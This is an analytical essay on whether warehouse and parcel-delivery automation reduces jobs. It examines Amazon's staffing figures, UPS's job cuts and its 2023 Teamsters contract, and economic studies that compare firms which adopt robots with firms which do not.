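Two figures from the Wall Street Journal circulated widely in 2025 as evidence that robots were already replacing Amazon's workers. *Amazon Now Employs Nearly as Many Robots as People in Its Warehouses* (Shibu, 2025) reports the newspaper's findings that Amazon had an average of 670 employees per facility in 2024, the fewest in 16 years, and that packages shipped per employee rose from about 175 in 2015 to about 3,870 in 2024.

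For the second of these, the Journal seems to have divided the parcels that Amazon delivers itself by everyone on its payroll, including programmers and supermarket cashiers. Multiplying 3,870 by Amazon's 1.56 million employees gives about 6 billion packages, close to the 5.9 billion that Amazon expected to deliver itself in 2023. The result can't be a measure of warehouse productivity, because at 175 packages a year, each employee would have handled less than one per working day.

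In 2015 Amazon delivered few of its own parcels. Transport Topics' *Amazon Is Its Own Biggest Mailman, Shipping 3.5 Billion Parcels* recounts that the company once relied entirely on carriers such as UPS and FedEx for the last mile, and began to build its own network after missed deliveries in the 2013 holiday season. The count of parcels Amazon delivered itself therefore excludes a box that a warehouse worker packed for UPS in 2015, but includes the same box packed for an Amazon van in 2024.

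Most of the rise in parcels per employee came before 2020. In 2019 Amazon put its own deliveries at 3.5 billion, while the investment bank Morgan Stanley put them at 2.5 billion. Amazon had about 800,000 employees at the end of that year, so it delivered roughly 3,100 to 4,400 parcels per employee. That is at least 80% of the 2024 level, and on Amazon's own count it is higher than in 2024. The comparison is rough because the totals may not cover the same countries. Even so, robots can account for little of the 22-fold increase.

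The calculation also excludes the drivers employed by Amazon's delivery contractors. There were already 75,000 of them in the United States in 2019, and every parcel they delivered raised output per Amazon employee.

The fall in employees per building is stronger evidence, but it too reflects several changes. Del Rey notes that some of it comes from Amazon's expansion into last-mile buildings, which need fewer people. If the Journal divided all 1.56 million employees by the number of facilities, Amazon had about 2,300 facilities. Adding 100 rural delivery stations with 170 workers each would then lower the average by about 20 people while creating 17,000 jobs.

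Same-day centers, which store, pack and sort orders under one roof near large cities, are a weaker explanation. Amazon said in 2023 that it would double their number (Fortune, 2023). Phenomenal World's *The Apotheosis of Point of Sale Data* (2026) counts 46 of them in 2023 and 79 by February 2026, with about 400 workers each in 2024. Removing 60 such sites from the calculation raises the average only from 670 to about 677. If small buildings explain much of the decline, they must be delivery stations, which are far more numerous.

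Automation is also part of the reason the same-day centers are small. In the first of them, people with scanners did nearly everything. Later ones have shelf-carrying robots and a machine that directs parcels to the right cart. Phenomenal World estimates that together these cut the workforce needed for a given volume by about 39%. The estimate starts from the newest centers, where stowers and pickers make up 30% of the staff and sorters 14%. A center would need three times as many stowers and pickers without the robots, and a quarter more sorters without the sorting machine. A center that has 100 workers would therefore need about 163 without this automation.

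The 39% figure is rough because both shares come from anonymous sources and the threefold gain from robots is one author's estimate for a different kind of building. If it is about right, a same-day center with 400 people would need roughly 650 without the machines, close to the average for all of Amazon's buildings. In that case, the size of the building and the amount of automation are compatible explanations. Sheheryar Kaoosji, a labor advocate quoted in The Independent's *Amazon Optimus Prime!*, sees less change at the smaller sites so far and expects the big cuts in "high-density facilities".

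The same centers also show how a company can spend its labor savings on service. In the high-shelf area for bulky goods, a picker normally collects about 100 packages an hour. One worker told Phenomenal World that the person assigned to orders promised within three hours picks two to ten packages every half hour. At those rates, very fast delivery takes at least five times as much picking labor per parcel. If customers come to expect it, Amazon could employ many people even in a heavily automated network. That outcome would best support Madan's argument, but Amazon may not keep paying for so much slack. Gig drivers make all the deliveries from these centers in their own cars, so Amazon's headcount doesn't include the driving jobs that fast delivery creates.

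### From the leak to late 2026

Amazon's total headcount barely helps to test the plans. Fortune (2025) put it at about 1.53 million, and Shibu at 1.56 million a few months earlier. The difference is small enough to be seasonal. Since then the company has cut roughly 30,000 corporate jobs, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, so a lower total in 2026 would be weak evidence of warehouse job losses. Amazon's most quoted prediction of job losses was also about office jobs. In a June 2025 memo, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that AI would reduce the company's "total corporate workforce". Shibu and The Independent both cite the memo in articles about warehouse robots.

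The record of individual machines and programs is more informative, and it is mixed. Amazon launched Blue Jay, a system of several robotic arms, just as the plans leaked. It was meant to do the work of three workstations at one, but Amazon had abandoned it by February 2026, only four months after the launch. According to the update to Greenawalt's announcement, the underlying technology will continue to support employees elsewhere. A firm that tries many designs will drop those that don't pay, so a launch is weak evidence about staffing, whether Amazon's publicists or its critics cite it.

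In June 2026 Business Insider reported on a program called Full Facility Load Balancing, which saves labor without new machines. It forecasts package flow, recalculates about every three minutes how many people each part of a warehouse needs, and recommends whom to move. Internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million hours and $193 million a year, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Seven million hours is about 3,500 full-time jobs, or 0.3% of Amazon's US workforce. Amazon called the numbers inaccurate, said they came from hypothetical models, and stressed that managers stay in charge.

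Fadilpasic (2026), in *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, reports that the system ran into trouble with managers. The fullest account is IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's second report. Some managers ignored the recommendations, asked engineers to switch off the automatic functions, or kept more people in their area than the software advised. Some of them believed the work needed those people. Amazon's planners concluded that good recommendations were not enough, and one document named enforcement as the goal for 2026.

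Amazon replied that the story's premise was wrong. It said it was testing the software at a small number of American warehouses, that the problems were neither widespread nor lasting, and that managers still made the final decisions. Both accounts can be true of a pilot. The episode matters for staffing forecasts because the 7 million hours depended on managers following the software's advice, and some didn't.

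Amazon may next automate its delivery stations, which remain mostly manual. In August 2026 Business Insider described an internal plan for "fully automated" stations called Project Tetromino, and Bishop (2026) followed up with the companies involved in *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations*. Part of the technology could come from Boxbot, a startup whose machines store parcels on trays and release them in the order a driver needs them. Boxbot says this is up to ten times faster than loading by hand.

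According to Business Insider, the document projected $103 million for a pilot site in 2028, five more sites in 2029 and ten in 2030, with total spending of more than $530 million by 2029. The stations would process packages 2.5 times faster than current ones. That is about $85 million for each of the five sites that follow the pilot. A rural station with 170 workers has a wage bill of $8.5 million, assuming a generous $50,000 a year each. Even if the machines replaced all of them, the investment would take ten years to pay back, not counting the cost of running the equipment. Tetromino would make sense only at much larger stations, or where speed and floor space are worth more than wages.

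An Amazon spokesperson told GeekWire that the details "are inaccurate and don't reflect our current plans" and described the project as an early-stage concept. The company said its work on delivery stations was "designed to complement and empower our workforce". It also planned to more than double its fleet of robotic arms during 2026.

### Exaggerated plans or softened words

A December 2025 article in the socialist magazine Jacobin argued that Amazon's plans overstate what the robots will do. The researchers Fox and Shorey (2025) criticized them as "augmentation-washing", a term modeled on greenwashing that describes a company presenting machines meant to reduce its need for workers as a way of helping workers.

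The skeptics' best evidence is Blue Jay, the managers who overruled the scheduling software, and the gap between 40 copies of Shreveport and 160,000 avoided hires. Amazon's internal warnings about its workforce have also been wrong before, or at least too early, as the 2021 memo was. But the 25% staffing reduction at Shreveport comes from a working building. If Amazon reached only that level across its network by 2033 while doubling its sales, it would employ about 1.35 million Americans, 450,000 fewer than the baseline of 1.8 million. Amazon could therefore fall well short of its target and still avoid a great deal of hiring.

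The charge of augmentation-washing concerns what a company says while it is planning something else, so it doesn't depend on whether the robots work. The advice about "cobots" supports the charge, although Amazon denies having adopted that advice. The stronger evidence is that executives told the board that robots would let the company sell twice as much with the same number of people, while its public statements were about how many people it hires. Both can be accurate, but someone who heard only the public statements wouldn't know that Amazon had estimated how many jobs it didn't intend to create.

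## Other operators, and promises written into labor contracts

Amazon's sales are growing, so most of the jobs its robots make unnecessary are ones it never fills, and outsiders can hardly count them. UPS, the American parcel carrier, has been automating while it shrinks, so its cuts are public. Unions also represent nearly 80% of its American employees, so some of its commitments on technology are in a contract. One more company can't settle whether Amazon is typical, but UPS shows what automation looks like at a company that isn't growing.

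UPS executives tell investors how many hours of work they have removed, rather than relying on the promise that machines will work alongside people. In October 2026 its chief executive, Carol Tomé, described "the most automated and efficient network in our history" (Yamanouchi, 2026, *Georgia-based shipping giant UPS raises outlook, boosts quarterly revenue*). UPS had about 490,000 employees in its 2024 annual report, which CTV News cites, and about 460,000 a year later.

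### Lost parcels or automation?

In early 2025 UPS agreed with Amazon, its largest customer, to carry less than half as many Amazon parcels by June 2026. About 60% of its Amazon business lost money, according to FreightWaves' *UPS sees higher profits in 2026 from network, Amazon downsizing*. Three months after announcing the cutback, UPS said it would eliminate 20,000 jobs and close 73 facilities. Fortune reported that UPS called the job cuts and closures "in line" with the volume it was losing, while its chief executive, Carol Tomé, also pointed to more automation.

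By October UPS had cut 34,000 operational jobs, 70% more than its target, according to Bloomberg Law's *UPS Jumps After Sweeping Job Cuts Push Profit Above Estimates* (2025). Its goal for Amazon parcels had not changed, so something else must explain the extra 14,000 cuts. Automation is one possible cause, but UPS was also turning away other low-priced parcels from online shops, and demand was weak.

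UPS's own explanations don't separate these causes. According to its *Form 10-K* for 2025, an annual filing to American regulators, UPS expanded an existing program to automate its American network and merge sorting operations in order to deal with the lost Amazon parcels. The filing reports combined results of 48,000 fewer operational positions (15,000 of them seasonal), 93 buildings closed and $3.5 billion saved. A company statement quoted in Fox Business' *UPS to cut 30,000 more jobs amid turnaround plan* also gave both reasons, matching expected volume and raising productivity "through additional automation".

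A rough calculation suggests that lost volume could explain the whole fall in hours. UPS has about 385,000 hourly employees, nearly half of them part-time. If full-timers work 2,000 hours a year and part-timers 1,000, together they work about 580 million hours to handle 5.2 billion packages, or just under 7 minutes per package. UPS carried about 1.6 million fewer packages a day in 2025 than in 2024, or nearly 400 million fewer over the year. At the average labor per package, that drop would have removed about 44 million hours, more than the 26.9 million UPS reported removing.

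Automation may still have saved labor. Labor rarely falls in proportion to volume, because a driver who has lost a few parcels still drives most of the route. UPS also began delivering its economy parcels itself in 2025, after years of handing many of them to the Postal Service for the last mile, and this added work. Both effects could hide labor savings from machines. But the 48,000 figure can't serve as an estimate of jobs lost to automation.

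The number of positions is also a poor measure of the amount of work. UPS (2026) told investors on its second-quarter call that it would eliminate about 50 million hours and nearly 78,000 operational positions over 2025 and 2026. Fifty million hours is equivalent to only about 25,000 full-time jobs for a year, because many of the positions were part-time or seasonal and some disappeared partway through a year.

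### Which buildings closed

Automation had a clearer effect on where the cuts fell. UPS said in January 2026 that it had 127 automated buildings and planned 24 more that year, and that processing a package cost 28% less in them than in its conventional buildings. Nando Cesarone, its head of operations at the time, said UPS closes older sites that need a lot of labor and moves their parcels to automated ones.

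Suppose UPS sends 10,000 parcels a day through a manual building with 100 workers and another 10,000 through an automated building with 72 (treating the 28% difference in cost as a difference in labor). If it lost half its parcels and ran both buildings half full, it would need 86 of its 172 workers. If it instead moved all the remaining parcels to the automated building and closed the manual one, it would need 72. Lost volume would then account for 86 of the 100 lost jobs, and automation for the other 14. But all 100 people worked in the manual building, and they could reasonably say that a machine now does their work.

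The share of UPS's American volume that passes through automated buildings rose from 64% to 68.5% in the year to mid-2026. If the 28% difference is accurate, the same method implies that this shift lowered the average cost of processing a package by about 1.5%. By comparison, American volume fell by 8.6% in 2025 alone. The machines that UPS installed in earlier years have a much larger effect on cost, since processing a package would cost about 24% more if none of the buildings were automated. Much of that difference is presumably labor that UPS would otherwise have hired.

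The 28% figure comes from UPS and compares different buildings. Automated sites may be larger or handle easier parcels, in which case automation accounts for less of the difference. But if the comparison includes the cost of buying and running the machines, labor per package must differ by more than 28%.

Better evidence on productivity comes from 2024, before the Amazon cutback began. UPS closed 45 sorting operations that year, including nine whole buildings, and sent 5% more volume through automated facilities. FreightWaves' *UPS forecasts softer peak shipping season* reports that packages per hour of work rose by 8%, saving 11 million hours. UPS's volume growth was far below the 8% needed to keep hours constant. Much of the gain came from merging operations, so robots account for only part of it. Still, these hours were cut because each package needed less work, so the headcount claim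 does not hold for them.

That saving also offset half of the year's wage increase under a new union contract. This fits the argument in automation theory that employers have the most to gain from saving labor where workers are well paid.

### Jobs that moved, and savings that stayed

Besides automation and Amazon, UPS's reasons for its cuts include the end of the pandemic boom in deliveries and the loss of customers during its 2023 labor negotiations, when a strike looked possible.

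| Cut at UPS | Size | Causes other than automation | Likely part played by automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management reductions, completed in 2025 | About 14,000 positions | Weak economy, customers lost during the 2023 negotiations | None that UPS names |
| Merged sorting operations, 2024 | 11 million hours | Merging of half-empty operations | Some, as more volume went through automated sites |
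| Operational cuts, 2025 | 26.9 million hours | Amazon parcels, other low-priced parcels, weak demand | Mostly in deciding which sites closed |
| Operational cuts planned for 2026 | About 25 million hours | Amazon parcels, economy parcels returned to the Postal Service | The same |

Some of the work moved to other employers. Amazon has been shifting parcels from UPS to its own network, where contractors employ the drivers. In December 2025 UPS also agreed to hand the final delivery of some economy parcels back to the Postal Service. UPS drivers lose this work, but for logistics as a whole the losses are partly transfers, so counting all of UPS's job cuts as industry losses would overstate the total.

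Automation can create demand if it makes delivery cheaper, but UPS has been raising its prices. Its average revenue per American package rose 7.1% in 2025. Some of that came from dropping cheap parcels, but in the fourth quarter higher base rates and changes in package characteristics such as weight added 3.4%, excluding the effects of fuel and the change in customers. In 2026 its chief financial officer, Brian Dykes, told analysts to expect revenue per package to grow faster than cost per package by half a percentage point to one point, which widens the profit margin. A firm that keeps its savings as profit can't expect them to attract many new parcels through lower prices.

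UPS could still win customers through better service. It has put radio tags on packages and sensors in its buildings and vans to track packages without manual scans, and Tomé credits the system with new business. Volume grew in the second quarter of 2026, excluding Amazon and the other low-priced parcels that UPS chose to drop. Tomé also said the sensors eliminate hundreds of millions of manual scans a year. If each scan takes two seconds, 500 million scans would take about 280,000 hours, which is only about 140 full-time jobs.

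### Shrinking without layoffs

UPS has made most of its job cuts without dismissing people. Dykes told Fortune (2025) that the first 34,000 came largely through attrition and buyouts, so some workers may have been dismissed, and that the cuts mostly affected part-time roles. For 2026, he said UPS planned no layoffs and would leave many part-time jobs unfilled when people quit. As far as the public record shows, the job-retention claim has mostly held even as UPS cut tens of thousands of jobs.

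Drivers are less likely to leave on their own, so UPS paid them to go. Its Driver Choice program was the main part of an $891 million after-tax charge in the second quarter of 2026. If drivers filled all 7,500 places, that is at most about $119,000 each, and the figure would be higher if some places stayed empty. The expense helps explain why UPS relied on ordinary turnover, which costs almost nothing, to cut part-time jobs.

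UPS was also preparing to hire 100,000 seasonal workers for the 2026 holidays, according to *UPS CFO on the strategic overhaul behind a $22.9 billion quarter* (Estrada, 2026). These jobs are temporary, like Amazon's 250,000.

### What the Teamsters' contract requires

All of these cuts happened under a contract that restricts new technology. The Teamsters union, which represents most UPS drivers and package handlers, negotiated it in 2023, and it runs to July 31, 2028. The union's president, Sean O'Brien, said at the time that the previous contract had only "very loose language" on the subject, FreightWaves reported.

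The Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023) requires UPS to bargain over the *effects* of introducing drones, driverless vehicles or platooning (trucks driving in a linked convoy), such as who moves to which job and on what pay. If the two sides can't agree, the dispute goes to the contract's grievance procedure. The union can therefore delay driverless vans and make them more expensive to introduce, but can't veto them. The Teamsters' summary for members (2023) makes the clause sound stronger, saying the new wording "prevents" UPS from introducing these technologies without first bargaining with the union.

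For other significant changes, including machines that reduce the number of workers in a job category, UPS must give the union written details at least 45 days ahead and meet to negotiate. After that, the clause no longer delays the change, even if some issues remain unresolved. The clause sets no minimum number of jobs.

The clause does more for the workers who stay. If new technology creates work that replaces or modifies what union members do, UPS must give them that work and any training they need. Most warehouse workers have no such right. If UPS wanted to give robot repair to outside technicians, it would have to justify the decision to the union.

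The contract also requires UPS to offer part-time employees at least 22,500 permanent full-time openings. At least 7,500 of these must be new jobs, and the other 15,000 can be ordinary vacancies. UPS must create 1,000 of the new jobs in the contract's third year, 3,000 in the fourth and 3,500 in the fifth and final year. This commitment is much firmer than a company's claim to have trained people for better jobs. But UPS creates the new jobs by combining existing part-time ones, so if each replaces two part-time jobs, the number of positions falls by 7,500.

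Set against the five claims, the contract protects individual workers much better than it protects the number of jobs:

| Claim | What the 2023 contract requires of UPS | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Job retention | Offer vacancies from a reorganization to members at other sites of the same local union before hiring outsiders | Whether there are enough vacancies |
| Headcount | Offer 22,500 full-time openings to part-timers | The total number of jobs |
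| Job quality | Impose no discipline based solely on technology | How varied or skilled the work is |
| Pay and promotion | Raise pay by $7.50 an hour over five years; give union members the new work that technology creates | How much new work there is |
| Safety | Assess noise at new or newly automated buildings | Injury rates |

Another clause requires UPS to raise the share of certain economy parcels that its own drivers deliver, instead of the Postal Service, from 42% to 50% by the end of the contract. The union expected this and a related change to create thousands of jobs. But a larger share can still mean fewer parcels if the total shrinks, and the volume of UPS's economy service fell by nearly 28% in the last quarter of 2025.

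A ban on specific machines is a stronger kind of protection. The 2025 contract between port employers and the dockworkers' union on the US East and Gulf Coasts bans fully automated terminals. That keeps people on the docks, but an employer could comply and still use fewer workers per container, for example by having one person supervise several cranes. To protect the number of jobs, a contract would have to set staffing levels or minimum hours.

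The Teamsters did win one limit on the size of the cuts. In an April 2026 settlement, UPS agreed to cap its Driver Choice buyout program at 7,500 drivers and to offer no further severance program before the contract ends, according to Bloomberg Law's *UPS Agrees to Cap Driver Buyout Offers in Teamsters Settlement* (2026). Drivers are free to refuse a buyout, and those who accept are content to leave, but the union loses a well-paid job that nobody will fill. The union was defending the headcount claim, since buyouts shrink the workforce while satisfying the job-retention claim. The settlement doesn't stop UPS from leaving jobs empty when drivers retire, and the cap lasts only until the contract expires in 2028.

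## Causal studies of firms that automate

UPS reports how many hours it cuts and Amazon reports how many people it hires, but neither can observe how many people it would employ today without its machines. Researchers estimate that number by comparing firms or sites that automated with others that did not. A simple comparison of the two groups is usually misleading and tends to make automation look better for employment than it is.

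Surveys of managers also make it hard to tell whether automation caused hiring. Automated Warehouse's *Mecalux, MIT study shows warehouse automation expands the workforce* describes a survey of more than 2,000 supply chain and warehousing professionals in 21 countries, run by an MIT laboratory and Mecalux, a maker of warehouse equipment. A manager may accurately report buying robots and then hiring more people, but the robots may have led to the hiring, or a big new customer may have led to both.

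### Which firms automate

Suppose two warehouses have 200 workers each. The first wins a client that will raise its orders by half, so it buys robots that cut labor per unit by a fifth, and it grows to 240 workers. The second has steady orders, buys no robots and stays at 200. Without the robots, the first warehouse would have needed 300 workers, so the robots reduced its employment by 60 jobs compared with what it would have been. Simply comparing the two warehouses would give the false impression that the robots added 40 jobs.

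Firms that automate differ from other firms before they buy machines. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) covers 55,390 French manufacturers. About 1% of them bought industrial robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms employed 20% of the sector's workers. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) follows Dutch industrial firms from 2009 to 2020. Workers at the firms that adopted robots earned an average of €32 an hour, compared with €24 at other firms. Before adopting robots, these firms already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots don't do.

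Scarce labor is another reason to automate. In *Robots and Firm Investment*, Benmelech and Zator (2023) used German administrative data to show that firms invest in robots when they have trouble finding workers, and employ more people afterward. The robots may not have caused that growth, because a firm with many vacancies will grow as soon as hiring gets easier, with or without them. American warehouse operators give the same reason for automating today. According to ITIF (2026), North American warehouse operators bought nearly 18,000 robots in the first half of 2026, while the sector's average wage reached nearly $27 an hour, up 5% in a year and 41% in a decade. The ten-year increase averages only 3.5% a year, so if pay is a guide, the shortage is fairly recent.

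Rental contracts also affect which firms automate. HuLog, a policy report on German warehouses, reports that leases typically last two to four years, shorter than in the past. The Mecalux survey found that automation takes two to three years to pay for itself, so an operator on a short lease might have to move out before recovering the cost. The German warehouses that automate are therefore probably those with long leases and secure customers, which were the most likely to keep their staff even without automation.

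Selection can also make robots look worse for employment than they are. A firm that is losing customers may automate to cut its costs, and a simple comparison with other firms would then attribute to the robots job losses caused by falling demand.

Researchers usually start with a *difference-in-differences* study, which subtracts the change in employment at similar firms without robots from the change at firms that bought them. This removes fixed differences between the two groups, such as size, but not growth that a firm expected when it ordered the robots. To remove that, researchers need an *instrumental variable*, an outside influence that led some workplaces to automate for reasons unrelated to their prospects. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* studies Japanese nursing homes, using regional differences in robot subsidies as the instrument. A home in an area with generous subsidies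 is more likely to buy robots but shouldn't otherwise differ from homes elsewhere. The robots made it easier to retain staff, and the homes employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts.

### 9,300 projects in one logistics company

The closest equivalent for logistics is Yilmaz and Peukert's working paper *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024, reissued 2025). They matched detailed records of labor and operations to 9,300 automation projects that a multinational company ran between 2019 and 2021. Some projects introduced service robots, which work outside factory production, and others introduced machine-learning software.

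One study used three outside events: supply-chain disruptions, pandemic travel restrictions, and a Trump administration ban on some imports of information and communication technology. A missing part, a closed border or a banned component can delay a project that a site would otherwise have finished. If the delays were unrelated to how fast each site was growing, then which sites automated first was almost random.

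Total labor cost rose after automation, which Yilmaz and Peukert attribute to higher demand for labor and greater use of temporary workers. Managers' hours fell, possibly because the technology made them more efficient. Revenue and profit rose as the company cut operational costs, used its warehouse space better and earned higher margins. In units that used software without robots, revenue and profit rose only half as much, which suggests that software and robots complement each other.

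This is the best direct evidence in logistics that machines can complement workers. It is compatible with Amazon's staffing estimate for Shreveport, which compared one building with and without the machines, because Yilmaz and Peukert also captured any extra business that the machines brought in. If a site cuts labor per unit by 10% and handles 20% more goods, it needs 8% more hours of work.

Labor cost is only a rough measure of the number of jobs, however. Suppose a site pays 100 workers €20 an hour, then replaces 20 of them with agency workers who cost €25 an hour, including the agency's fee. Its labor cost rises by 5% although total hours stay the same. Yilmaz and Peukert found higher demand for labor, so the company probably bought more hours, but hours may have grown less than cost.

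Managers' hours fell at this company while other workers' hours seem to have grown, so there may have been fewer management posts for warehouse workers to move up to. This counts against Brady's idea that people whose tasks disappear could move into supervision. Technician posts could have made up for the loss, but only if the company filled them with warehouse workers.

### Can one company's boom years settle the question?

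The outside events may not have been fully random. A broken supply chain delays both robots and the goods that a warehouse stores. Travel restrictions coincided with lockdowns, which kept some workers at home and sent many shoppers online. If the sites with the longest delays also had the fewest goods to handle, the comparison would make automation look better for jobs than it was. The import ban is more convincing because it had nothing to do with the virus, though it could have reduced business at warehouses that store electronics.

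The timing may matter even more. For much of 2020 and 2021, online shops had more orders than they could easily ship, so a site could use any added capacity immediately. Economic theory predicts that automation is most likely to benefit workers when so much demand is unmet. Yilmaz and Peukert's estimate is therefore more relevant to Amazon's growing network than to UPS, whose American volume is shrinking.

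Three years is also a short time. Installing a new system takes extra people, because the old process has to keep running while staff learn the new one and fix its mistakes. Some of the temporary workers may have been needed only for that changeover, in which case the extra demand for labor would have faded after 2021. It's equally possible that demand kept rising as the sites learned to use their machines.

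All 9,300 projects belong to one company, so the large number makes the estimates more precise but not more general. The projects share a hiring policy, for example, and a company that preferred permanent staff might have bought the same robots and filled the extra work with permanent jobs.

Comparing sites within a company can also make a transfer of work look like growth. Suppose a company has two warehouses, each with 100 workers who handle 1,000 orders a day. One automates and cuts its labor per order by 10%, and the company moves 200 orders a day to it from the other.

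| | Orders per day before | Workers before | Orders per day after | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated warehouse | 1,000 | 100 | 1,200 | 108 |
| Manual warehouse | 1,000 | 100 | 800 | 80 |
| Whole company | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 188 |

Suppose a company moves work from a manual warehouse to an automated one, and the automated warehouse gains 8 workers while the manual one loses 20. A difference-in-differences study comparing the two would estimate that automation added 28 jobs, although the company employs 12 fewer people. UPS does move parcels from manual to automated buildings. It isn't known whether the company that Yilmaz and Peukert studied did the same, but since revenue and profit rose, its automated sites must have gained business from somewhere. The evidence for the headcount claim would be stronger if it showed that the company's total hours rose more than those of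 similar companies.

Cirillo, Massimo and colleagues recently reported in *Logistics Under Automation and Digitalisation* that automatic guided vehicles, which carry goods around a warehouse, have not replaced human labor, because managers value people's flexibility. This supports the claim that workers keep their jobs when firms automate, and it suggests a limit on how much firms will want to automate. It doesn't rule out that firms hired fewer people than they would have without the vehicles.

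In a study of American warehouse work, Bouquet (2026) estimates that about 370,000 full-time workers, or 17% of the total, work in the 15% of activities most exposed to AI. This estimate identifies work that AI could affect, but doesn't show whether AI will add or remove jobs. The 17% figure also depends heavily on the cutoff, because if workers were spread evenly across activities, any 15% of the activities would contain 15% of the workers.

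### Jobs taken from competitors

Studies of whole firms avoid the problem of transfers between sites, and most find that firms with robots grow. In the French study by Acemoglu and colleagues, total hours rose 10.9% more at firms that bought robots than at similar firms. The robot buyers also produced about 10% more value added per hour, so each euro of value added needed about 9% less labor. In the Dutch study, adopters' output rose 14.9% and their hours rose 4.3%, which also implies about 9% less labor per unit of output. When labor per unit falls 9%, output must grow about 10% to keep total hours from falling, and adopters in both countries grew by more than that.

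The gain in hours was smaller at larger firms. When the French study weights firms by employment, the increase in hours halves to 5.4%. This matters for logistics because the most prominent promises come from very large employers.

Much of the adopters' growth seems to have come from rivals, so even if robots caused it, it supports the headcount claim only for the adopters themselves. The French study compares firms in the same main industry that sell different shares of their products in markets where competitors use robots. When competitors' robot adoption, measured by their share of sales, rose by 10 percentage points, a firm's employment fell by 2.5%. Over the period, adopters' gains added 0.7% to industry employment and their competitors' losses subtracted 3.9%, a net loss of 3.2%.

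Acemoglu and colleagues found losses among Dutch competitors too. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference) in rivals' robot adoption reduced hours worked at firms without robots by 6%. Something else, such as other new technology, could have been hurting the same industries, so they predicted Dutch adoption from the spread of robots through those industries in South Korea and Taiwan five years earlier. Dutch conditions could hardly have caused that earlier spread.

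American factories show the same split. In *Robots and Work*, Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025) compared manufacturing plants that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022 with plants in the same industries and labor markets that did not. Employment rose by about 15% at the adopters and fell at the plants without robots. Job postings at the adopters rose by about 150%, so postings can greatly overstate a company's growth.

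Estimates for whole industries and regions are more mixed. Benmelech and Zator find that employment fell only modestly in the German industries and regions most exposed to robots. The Dutch study cites research in which investment in advanced equipment did not hurt low-skilled workers in Finland, and research in which growth in other sectors made up for local manufacturing losses in Germany. The French estimate of a 3.2% loss leaves out growth in other sectors. If robots make delivery cheaper, online sellers may hire more people, and a study limited to warehouses and carriers would miss those jobs. County employment figures could capture some of them, as well as job losses at local rivals of firms that automate.

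Nearly all of these firms are manufacturers, which is the main limitation in applying the headcount claim to logistics. The Dutch sample includes transport and logistics, but only 0.6% of those firms adopted robots, compared with 2.1% in manufacturing. The Dutch study also identifies adopters by their imports of industrial robots, a customs category that may exclude many of the carts used in warehouses. Still, losses to rivals could be larger in parcel delivery than in manufacturing, because an online shop can switch carriers more easily than a carmaker can replace the supplier of a custom part.

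### Who gets the extra work

In the Dutch study, total hours at the adopting firms rose by 4.3%, but the hours of people who already worked there, or recently had, fell by about 2%. New hires account for the difference. The existing workers were about as likely as before to have a job, which supports the job-retention claim. But Acemoglu and colleagues think strict Dutch rules on dismissal may be part of the reason, so the finding may not apply to American warehouses.

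Hourly wages at the adopting firms fell by about 5% for workers in routine manual jobs that robots can do and rose by about 3.5% for everyone else. When the same workers were followed over time, the loss shrank to about 1%, too small to distinguish reliably from zero, and the gain to 1.5%. Adopting firms already employed workers with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots don't do, so a comparison that didn't follow the same people would have attributed some of their pay to the robots.

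Deng, Müller and colleagues (2024) found no loss of employment in any occupation or age group after German factories adopted robots. However, turnover among low-skilled workers rose sharply, so an employer could claim that automation had eliminated no jobs even though many more workers had left and been replaced.

The greater use of temporary workers that Yilmaz and Peukert found has a parallel in other industries. *Automation, Trade Unions and Involuntary Atypical Employment* (2024) finds that industrial robots increased involuntary part-time and fixed-term work in 13 EU countries from 2006 to 2018. The effect was smaller where union coverage was higher. Software had no robust effect.

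Logistics relies on temporary workers with or without robots. German logistics had 192,000 agency workers in 2024, more than any other sector, according to HuLog. Automation could increase this reliance if robots make jobs quicker to learn, because agency workers can then be useful on their first day. Operators with expensive machines also still need people they can add or drop as orders change. Such jobs count fully toward the headcount claim, although they offer less security than the company's promise might suggest. Payroll data can't show what these jobs are like to do, which *Unfulfilled* (2025) explores through workers' experiences with collaborative robots.

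### How far each design can test the headcount claim

Employers' claims about headcount usually concern their own firms, while the public is more likely to care about the total number of jobs. Research designs differ in which of these they can measure.

| Comparison | Result | What could mislead about an employer's jobs | What it leaves out of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites within one logistics company (Yilmaz and Peukert) | More demand for labor, more temporary work | Orders moved from sites without machines | Losses at other companies |
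| American plants with and without robots (Adrianto and colleagues) | Employment up about 15% at adopters | Growth that the firm expected; orders moved between plants | The size of competitors' losses |
| Dutch firms with and without robots (Acemoglu and colleagues) | Hours up 4.3% at adopters, down at competitors | Growth that the firm expected | Jobs in other industries |
| French industries, adding up adopters and competitors (Acemoglu and colleagues) | Employment down 3.2% | Adopters' gains are hidden in the total | Jobs in other industries |

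The first firm to automate can truthfully claim that doing so increased its headcount, but the claim becomes harder to sustain as competitors follow. After accounting for competitors, the French estimates put an adopter's employment gain at about 3.5%, though this figure is imprecise and the true gain might be zero. A firm's employment falls by 2.5% for each 10 percentage points of adoption by competitors. Roughly, then, a 3.5% gain disappears when competitors with about 14% of the market's sales also have robots.

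Large American carriers passed that point some time ago, since UPS and Amazon both use automation for most of their parcels. If parcel delivery behaves like French manufacturing, a carrier that automates now can't expect to gain many jobs by taking customers from its rivals, but it might keep some customers it would otherwise have lost to them. UPS could then correctly say that it employs more people than it would have without its machines, even if the industry employs fewer because every carrier has bought them.

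## Employment statistics, and how earlier forecasts turned out

Official statistics cover a whole industry, including the firms that lost business to automated rivals. The Bureau of Economic Analysis counted 576,000 employees in American warehousing in 2004 (*Full-time and part-time employees*) and 1.88 million in 2024. Employment more than tripled while robots spread, which seems to support the headcount claim, but the totals don't show how many people warehouses would have employed without robots, and much of the growth came from online shopping, which took work out of shops.

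### The boom ended in 2022

Warehouse employment rose by a third between 2004 and 2014 and grew to two and a half times its 2014 level by 2022. It fell by almost 4% in 2023 and had recovered a little over half of that loss by 2025.

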